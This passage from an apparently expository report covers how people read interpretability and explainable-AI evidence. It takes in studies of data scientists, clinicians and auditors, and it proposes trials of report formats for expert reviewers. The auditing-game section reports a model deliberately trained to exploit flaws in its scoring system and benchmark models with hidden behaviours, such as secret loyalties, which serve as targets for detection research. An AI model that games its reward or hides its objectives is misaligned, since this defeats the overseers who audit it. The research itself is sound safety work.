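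Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, randomly assigning some to see the real charts and others to see charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Few people in either group voiced suspicion. Only 18.3% of all respondents gave the model a low rating for readiness.

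All the participants had access to a tutorial, but no more than 5.6% could accurately say what the score on any of the charts represented, and roughly half showed no understanding of it. MIT Technology Review's 2020 report on the study, *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse*, quotes Kaur as particularly surprised that people made up stories to justify oddities in the data. An attribution graph gives a reviewer at least as much material for such stories.

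Experience helped somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. These correlations with confidence were weak (−0.17 and −0.27), so experience accounted for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence. The analysis was exploratory, and some experienced participants relied on intuition and barely examined the charts.

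Everyone in the 2020 studies had a tool, so the results can't show whether people would have done better without one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They divided 119 machine learning practitioners among five set-ups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about a similar model and its data.

| Set-up | Average time on the questions | Correct answers |
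|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 19.7 minutes | 59% |
| Charts from an additive model | 3.9 minutes | 44% |
| Charts from SHAP | 4.6 minutes | 42% |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 41% |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 4.6 minutes | 42% |

The scores with tools are even worse than they look because random guessing would score 40%, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct. Participants weren't choosing at random, but often picked a wrong answer that looked right on the chart. Kaur and colleagues call this satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

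The group without tools still had some access to explanations. Participants could ask for up to five hints, some of which led to the same sort of chart, and this group used about three, twice as many as people who had static charts from the start. It also read more documentation and wrote more of its own code. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that charts are useless than that practitioners think less when given a finished one.

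The researchers had expected interactive tools to encourage more careful thought, but people who used them took no longer, scored no better and reported more mental effort than those with static charts. Some complained about the number of colours, words and controls. Similarly, an interactive attribution graph lets reviewers explore and check a finding if they are determined to, but it may not make them more likely to do so.

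In this experiment, prior experience did not predict who would settle for a plausible answer. This may be compatible with the 2020 survey, because the two studies measured different things. The survey tested whether participants could read the charts, for example by identifying which input ranked third. The later experiment's questions were about the model and the data, so reading the chart correctly wasn't always enough. Experience may help more with reading charts than with answering those questions. The experiment's participants also joined through social media and mailing lists and rated their own experience. Naqvi and colleagues had trouble with online recruits, which is a reason for some caution.

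### Why specialists may prefer the dense version

In their final sample, Naqvi and colleagues watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on a dataset about who survived the Titanic. The novices then answered 80.9% of ten questions correctly and the experts 74.2%. With so few people, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 21 percentage points, so the result is too uncertain to establish expertise reversal. The experts were also young, since all the participants were between 21 and 30.

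How people used the charts is more informative than the scores. Novices went through them one by one, asked what the colours and axes meant, and returned to them before answering. They also tended to treat the output as true. Experts started with their own hypotheses, studied one chart of each type and skimmed the rest. They were more sceptical, but sometimes wrongly so. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two told these sources apart.

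Novices liked simple bar charts and found denser charts cluttered. Experts distrusted the bar charts as too simple and preferred tables and plots that let them compare cases and draw their own conclusions. They also wanted to know how the software had calculated the values.

This suggests that a simplified graph may not satisfy expert reviewers. An official sees a diagram with a dozen boxes as a helpful summary, but a specialist may see it as someone else's conclusion and want the hundreds of features behind it. Experts don't necessarily review better with the version they prefer, since someone who asks for the full graph may then skim it. A presenter could reasonably give specialists the full graph and still put the few facts that would change a verdict where even a skimming reader will find them.

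### Clinicians given explanations with wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps a professional reject a wrong conclusion, which the studies of data scientists had not tested. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases also included an AI model's prediction. The model was either standard or deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

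Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| AI advice | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that the clinicians had lost, and that difference could have been due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2).

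Clinicians did not regain most of their lost accuracy when shown heat maps, although this should have been a favourable case for explanations. A model that bases its diagnoses on patients' age instead of their lungs produces heat maps that highlight irrelevant parts of the X-ray, much like the mark outside the lung in Fok and Weld's example, and clinicians know enough anatomy to notice. The interval includes a worthwhile benefit of up to 7 points, so the heat maps may have alerted some of them.

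Neurosurgeons gained little from similar maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The conditions came one after another, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In both studies, the prediction affected the professionals' decisions much more than the explanation did.

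The same could happen with interpretability reports. For a reviewer, reading "we found no evidence of hidden goals" at the top of a page is like seeing the prediction. Once the reviewer has formed a judgement from that sentence, the graphs and scores underneath may do little to change it, even if they are accurate and conflict with the conclusion. The comparison is loose, because a clinician in an experiment spends minutes on a case, whereas METR spent weeks on a report and sent back questions.

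### What auditing games can show

Auditing games use material closer to what reviewers examine. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created the task that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later adapted for AI agents. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring system, then asked four teams of researchers, who didn't know this, to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

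Access probably mattered, but four teams are too few to establish that. If one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. The successful teams also had two advantages, and one of them, the training data, might have been enough by itself, since the AI agents often found the flaws using only that data.

The game provides very little evidence about presentation because no team received a presenter's write-up. The teams chose which features to look at and which experiments to run, so they knew how each piece of evidence had come about, and nobody had divided, highlighted or explained it for them. A reviewer, by contrast, starts from a finished write-up. A test of presentation could still follow the game in having organisers who know the right answer and participants who don't.

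*AuditBench* (2026) uses AI agents as the investigators to repeat this kind of exercise on a much larger scale. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers gave an agent different sets of tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. The agent did best with tools that only let it question the model from outside, though interpretability tools sometimes helped. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not make the agent more successful.

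That gap has at least three possible causes. The agent might not have used the tool, might not have recognised the important part of its output, or might have recognised it without finding the right explanation. A better layout could help mainly with the second. Human reviewers can fail in the same three ways, so presenting evidence to them doesn't guarantee that it will affect their verdict.

However, AI agents are poor substitutes for people in research on layout. They don't share people's working memory limit of about four items, and they can read 724 unmarked features without getting tired or skipping to the summary. They also have their own weaknesses, such as Gemini's trouble with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. A result from 56 models is statistically much stronger than one from four teams, but it applies to AI agents rather than human readers.

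### How far each finding is from an audit

None of these studies tested segmentation, signalling or analogies on people judging evidence about a model's internals. Any recommendation for such reviewers must therefore be inferred from other evidence, some of it less directly relevant. The table compares the main bodies of evidence with an experiment that would test these aids directly.

| Readers | Professionals? | Evidence about how a model works? | Judging a conclusion that may be wrong? | Which aid was tested? |
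|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientists with charts | Yes | Yes, but only the effect of inputs | Partly | None |
| Teams in the auditing game | Yes | Yes | No, they looked for the answer themselves | None |
| Clinicians with AI advice | Yes | Partly | Yes | Heat maps, a form of signalling |
| Breast-screening readers | Yes | No | Yes | Signalling |
| Laypeople in the skin-cancer task | No | Partly | Yes | Analogies |
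| Students | Mostly no | No | No | All three |

Most studies of these aids used students, and the studies with the most suitable readers and material didn't test any of the aids. Signalling is the only aid with direct evidence from professionals who had to decide whether something was wrong.

Technically trained reviewers will probably sometimes accept a chart they can't explain, since the data scientists did this with charts of ordinary inputs such as age and education, after a tutorial. Features and attribution graphs are less familiar, so reviewers are unlikely to find them easier. The main difference is that no one in those studies had to sign a published review, and someone who does may take more care.

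The evidence that wrong or missing highlights will mislead reviewers is somewhat less direct, because it comes from medicine. Screening readers with many years of experience missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked, and heat maps did not clearly protect clinicians from biased advice. Medical images are very different from transcripts, and these professionals made each decision quickly. But the mechanism, in which a reader takes the absence of a mark as reassurance, doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine.

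The advice about analogies for specialists and the claim that signals will help an official more than a researcher both rest mainly on studies of students. Both fit the theory of expertise reversal, but both could fail for reviewers, who read to find faults rather than to learn. A presenter who follows the advice about analogies should at least make them easy to skip.

The case for segmentation requires the most extrapolation to expert reviewers. It relies on students' results on tests of memory and transfer, and on a difference between more and less knowledgeable learners that another experiment did not reproduce. Dividing a dense report is still worth trying because it removes no evidence, and specialists who would have divided the material differently can ignore the headings.

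## Testing a report on its readers

Presenters can try a report on some of the people who will use it, rather than wait for someone else to test these aids on expert reviewers, but they need a good measure. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 papers on people making decisions with AI and found that researchers measured the same thing, such as trust, in quite different ways.

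### What to ask a reader

| Measure | A question about the flattery probe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's behaviour | How many of 100 new prompts would get a flattering answer with the direction suppressed? | Whether the reader would use this knowledge in a decision |
| Restating the claim with its limits | What would you tell a colleague this finding shows? | Whether the reader only memorised the wording |
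| Finding a planted error | Is anything on this page wrong or missing? | False alarms, unless some pages are sound |
| Deciding correctly | Should the laboratory use this probe to choose conversations for people to read? | Why the reader decided that way |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | How sure are you of that answer? | Whether the reader is right often enough |

Prediction questions come in two kinds, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines. In forward simulation, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Some readers could predict correctly without any explanation, so what matters is the improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this explanation utility:

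*P*(correct prediction | with explanation) − *P*(correct prediction | no explanation)

Suppose 70% of reviewers who read the flattery report correctly predict the effect of suppression, compared with 55% of reviewers who saw only the prompts. The report's utility is then 15 percentage points. *Pando* (2026) warns that evaluations without this kind of check can reward a plausible story that doesn't improve predictions. A presenter with too few readers for two groups can question the same people before and after they see the explanation, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), but the first round of questions may teach them what to look for.

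Restatements show which limits a reader remembers. A scorer can check whether each reviewer mentions that most flags were wrong, or that nobody has tested the effect on deserved praise. The presenter should take the page away first so that reviewers can't copy from it. Two people should score the answers without knowing which version each reviewer read, and report how well they agreed. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

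κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often the scorers agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. This measure is the closest to what happens when an official passes on a finding in half a sentence.

Planting errors in a report tests whether reviewers can catch a presenter's mistakes, and experts miss most of the planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers found about three or fewer of the nine errors in each paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that training helped little in trials of this kind.

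Missing information may be especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would have scored very well. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions of information, not inserted mistakes. Human reviewers might likewise fail to notice that the flattery report no longer has its comparison with a random direction. A standard layout with a heading for the comparison could help, because an empty section is easier to see than a missing sentence, but a presenter would have to test this guess.

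A decision question comes closest to the reviewer's real job. However, reviewers can make the right decision for reasons unrelated to the report, as METR did when it agreed with Anthropic about automated research based on other evidence. Also asking reviewers how confident they are gives more information. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a reviewer's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. If two reviewers each get 7 of 10 claims right, one who is always 70% confident scores 0.21, while one who is always 95% confident scores 0.27 because of overconfidence.

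### Why ratings and proxy tasks can mislead

Prediction questions are easy to score, but people may treat an explanation differently when they have a decision to make. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and was right three-quarters of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

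In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and had to predict the AI's decision. In the actual task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
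| Actual task: people who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Actual task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Judged by the proxy task alone, the explanations would have seemed to work equally well. Asking people in the actual task which explanation they preferred would have favored the list of ingredients, although people caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They think the tasks differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can ignore it and accept the AI's advice when making their own decision.

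Even asking people to think aloud may change what they do. When 11 people did the actual task while describing their thoughts, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely. But the group was small, and most of them were graduate students, who may have had different tastes from the online workers in the main experiments.

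Auditors have to form a view of what the model will do, so prediction is less of a proxy for them than it was for people judging meals, who had no need to predict the AI. But prediction questions could make auditors study figures they would otherwise skim, so a test should ask for the decision first and leave predictions and thinking aloud until afterwards.

### PatchLens: interpretability methods for non-experts

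Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, used several of these measures to test a website that lets people without a background in AI research run two interpretability methods on a large language model. One is activation patching. The other is logit lens, which shows the words that an activation comes closest to. A language model normally turns only its last activation into scores for the next token, by multiplying it by a matrix *W*. Logit lens applies the same step to the activation *h* at every earlier layer *l*:

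scores at layer *l* = *W* *h*ₗ

The top words often look unrelated to the prompt in early layers and settle on the model's answer in later ones. The method is approximate. Like a probe, it can't show whether the model uses the information it finds, and the top words may leave out information the model does use.

Before designing the website, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used logit lens through a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found something potentially interesting. One entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly in several layers before the model settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student couldn't see how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heat maps, the usual way of showing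 these results, and students struggled to relate the heat map to the model.

Several students also wanted to change an activation and see what happened, which is why PatchLens includes patching. Some said they trusted logit lens because of their conversations with the workshop leaders, not because of its output. A presenter who explains a finding in person could similarly win trust without making the evidence clearer.

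PatchLens displays a grid of words, with a row for each token in the prompt and a column for each layer. The user patches an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. With the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, dragging a single cell changes the answer from Rome to Paris, and a third grid shows which cells changed.

Some design choices in PatchLens are forms of segmentation and signalling. The largest model has 126 layers and only 8 to 12 fit on a screen, so users can fold layers away. When a user selects a cell, PatchLens highlights its row, its column and the earlier cells that could have influenced it, and dims the others instead of hiding them. Two people in a pilot found the interface crowded, but Lincroft and colleagues kept the density so users could see how the prediction develops across layers.

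They also put an explanation of what each method can and can't show beside its results, arguing that people won't read a caveat together with a result if the two are in different places. They didn't test this separately, but there is some support for it in medicine. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* describes a trial in which members of guideline panels answered questions about a study's time frame better when that information was in the table and not only in the footnotes.

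### What the PatchLens comparison found

Lincroft and colleagues then randomly assigned online participants to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to the parts of a language model. After excluding some participants, they analysed results from 61 people. Everyone took the same 13-question test after using their assigned tool.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
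|---|---|---|
| Average test score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The PatchLens group scored 1.22 questions lower than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95% interval from 2.78 lower to 0.34 higher. Transformer Explainer may therefore teach this material considerably better, or PatchLens may teach it very slightly better. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more. The Transformer Explainer group also started out more interested in AI, and one question relied on the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. Without that question, the gap was 0.91 questions out of 12. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't show how much anyone learned.

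Users of the two tools rated their own understanding almost equally, with PatchLens users slightly higher. Lincroft and colleagues converted these ratings to percentages and compared them with test scores. PatchLens users rated themselves above their scores on six of nine topics, and Transformer Explainer users on only one. However, the conversion is rough, and fifteen people gave themselves the same rating on every topic. PatchLens users also reported clearly lower mental demand. A researcher who had asked users only about effort and understanding would have judged PatchLens the better tool and missed the possibility that its users had learned less.

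The groups differed most in whether people wrote their own prompts. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial invites users to try their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with a prompt already entered. Many PatchLens users adapted questions from the tutorial. One lesson used a sentence about a favourite colour to show that the model has only the information in the prompt, and one user rewrote the sentence to be about a favourite pet. A presenter who wants reviewers to run their own checks could supply a question to adapt, though the study can't show whether people who wrote more prompts understood more.

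The two groups also reported different difficulties. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with 10% of Transformer Explainer users. Jargon or missing background knowledge was mentioned by 45% of Transformer Explainer users and about 10% of PatchLens users. These figures come from short answers to open questions, so they reflect what people chose to mention.

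The main limitation for someone presenting interpretability findings is that the test questions were about how chatbots produce text, such as what a model takes as input and whether its stated confidence means anything. None asked people to interpret a patching result or judge a claim about one. The two tools also taught different content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of folded layers, dimmed cells or nearby caveats. Lincroft and colleagues accept that this version of PatchLens only partly succeeds in stating a result's limits where people read the result.

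### A trial for expert reviewers

A trial of presentation should give reviewers the same evidence in two formats. Suppose the presenter of the invented flattery probe writes a dense report in continuous prose, with the limitations at the end. An aided version divides the same facts by claim, puts the decisive figures in bold and places each caveat beside its result. The trial will show whether the aided version is worth using, but not which of its changes helped.

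The closest precedent is a trial with 65 health professionals at a Kenyan guideline workshop, reported in *Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development* (Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues, 2013). Each participant received evidence on three topics, one as a full review, one as a review with a summary table, and one as a review preceded by a short summary and a narrative report. Participants rated this last format clearer than the review alone, by 0.52 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 0.99), but they answered 62% of questions correctly with it and 70% with the review alone. That difference could have been due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect differences under 40 percentage points.

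The flattery trial could rotate formats in the same way. It would need three more short reports on other invented findings, because nobody can read the flattery report twice with fresh eyes. Each reviewer would read all four reports:

- one dense and sound
- one dense and flawed
- one aided and sound
- one aided and flawed

Random assignment would decide which report a reviewer saw in which version, and in what order.

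Each report would make six claims, and reviewers would decide whether the evidence supported each one, much as METR did. The evidence would support all six claims in a sound report but only three in a flawed one. The organisers could create the flaws by breaking the rules for a well-stated claim. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, researchers similarly used medical reporting guidelines to put ten errors into each of five papers.

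In the flattery report, one flawed claim could be that 73% of the probe's flags were right, when the table shows that 180 of 670 were right and 73% were wrong. Another could be that suppressing this direction reduces flattery more than suppressing others would, after the organisers have deleted the result for the random direction. A third could be that the probe will catch 90% of flattery in ordinary use, when the presenter has tried it only on these 10,000 conversations. Specialists who aren't taking part should agree on the correct answers before the trial starts.

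Someone who doesn't know what the flaws will be should add the bold type. The organisers can then put some flaws in bold sentences and others in plain ones, and report the results for the two groups separately. An average over all the flaws could hide poor results on the flaws in plain sentences, as in breast screening.

Without sound reports, a reviewer who rejected everything would get full marks. A fairer score for each format is

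½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected).

A reviewer who accepts every claim or rejects every claim scores 50%. The organisers should name this score as the main outcome in advance. If they tested five independent measures, they would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level, even if the format had no effect.

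Reviewers should judge the claims and give their confidence before doing anything else. Restatements and predictions can follow, with ratings of clarity last. The organisers should set the same time limit for each report, or at least record how long people take, because segmentation can improve results by making readers spend longer on the page. With half an hour for each report, the trial would take each reviewer two hours.

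Such a trial would still be simpler than an audit, because reviewers would judge short reports alone and couldn't question the developer.

### How many reviewers the trial needs

A trial has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. For two separate groups and the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of people in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

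For *d* = 0.5, the formula gives 63 people per group, which a small correction raises to about 64. If the standard deviation of reviewers' scores were 16 percentage points, *d* = 0.5 would be a difference of 8 points. For *d* = 0.37, the average effect in the meta-analysis of Mayer's experiments, each group would need about 115 people. The PatchLens study, with around 30 people in each group, could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.7 or larger.

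The trial needs far fewer people if each reviewer sees both formats, because it can then compare reviewers with themselves. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, gives the formula for converting the effect size:

*d*_z = *d* / √(2(1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the correlation between people's scores in the two formats, and *d*_z is the average difference between a person's two scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. When *r* = 0.5, the two effect sizes are equal. The study needs about 7.85 / *d*_z² reviewers, plus two or three to correct for the small sample.

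| Design | Total for *d* = 0.5 | Total for *d* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 128 | 230 |
| Each reviewer sees both formats, *r* = 0.5 | 34 | 60 |

The figure of 34 depends heavily on the correlation. The trial would need about 53 reviewers if *r* were only 0.2, and about 15 if it were 0.8. A low correlation is quite possible because each reviewer would see only three flawed claims in each format, so luck would affect the scores. More claims per report would help. Confusing the two effect sizes can also lead to a trial that is much too small. In one of Brysbaert's examples, the same reaction times give 0.96 by one definition and 0.31 by the other.

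A reviewer who sees both formats may learn from an aided report to look for a comparison, then look for one in a dense report too. This could make the aided format look less useful than it is. Random ordering spreads the effect over the formats but doesn't remove it.

Because of expertise reversal, the presenter may also want separate results for officials and specialists, which would take about 34 readers in each group. Few organisations could recruit 34 interpretability specialists, so several laboratories and outside evaluators would probably have to run the trial together.

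For specialists, the presenter may only want to know that the aids do no harm. Finding no statistically significant difference doesn't establish this. To address the problem, the researchers who compared two tables of medical evidence in *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format of the Summary-of-Findings* set a margin in advance and would accept the new table only if the results ruled out a larger loss of understanding. Narrow margins require many people. By Brysbaert's figures, showing that an effect lies between −0.2 and 0.2 takes about 215 people if each sees both formats, or two groups of 430 if each sees only one.

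### A check with three reviewers

Most teams will have far fewer participants than this. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, course notes on interpretability, says even a study of three to five people is valuable if it measures performance and not just trust. Brysbaert, however, calls pilot studies "next to worthless" for estimating the size of an effect. The two views are compatible, because a few readers can show that a sentence is confusing but not how many other people it would confuse.

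The three reviewers should not have worked on the finding, and should know about as much as the people who will read the final report. Explanations that helped weaker AI readers misled stronger ones in the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, so a colleague's reaction may be a poor guide to an official's. The check takes about an hour with each person:

1. Give the reviewer two short findings, one sound and one with a planted flaw, and say that either could contain errors. Change which finding is flawed from one reviewer to the next.
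2. Ask whether the evidence supports each claim, and how confident the reviewer is.
3. Take the pages away and ask for each claim and its most important limit, in two sentences.
4. Ask for a prediction. For the flattery probe, it could be whether a larger or smaller share of flags would be right if flattery were ten times rarer.
5. Return the pages and ask the reviewer to go through them aloud, pointing out where they hesitated or misread something.

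If a sentence misleads half of all readers, there is an 88% chance that it will mislead at least one of three reviewers. If it misleads one reader in ten, the chance is only 27%. One serious misreading is therefore a good reason to rewrite a sentence, but three correct answers are weak evidence that it is clear, because the 95% upper limit on the share of readers it would mislead is still 63%.

The check also can't show that the new layout is better than the old one or that the rewritten sentence fixes the problem. The same three people already know what the sentence is supposed to mean, so the presenter has to find a new reader.
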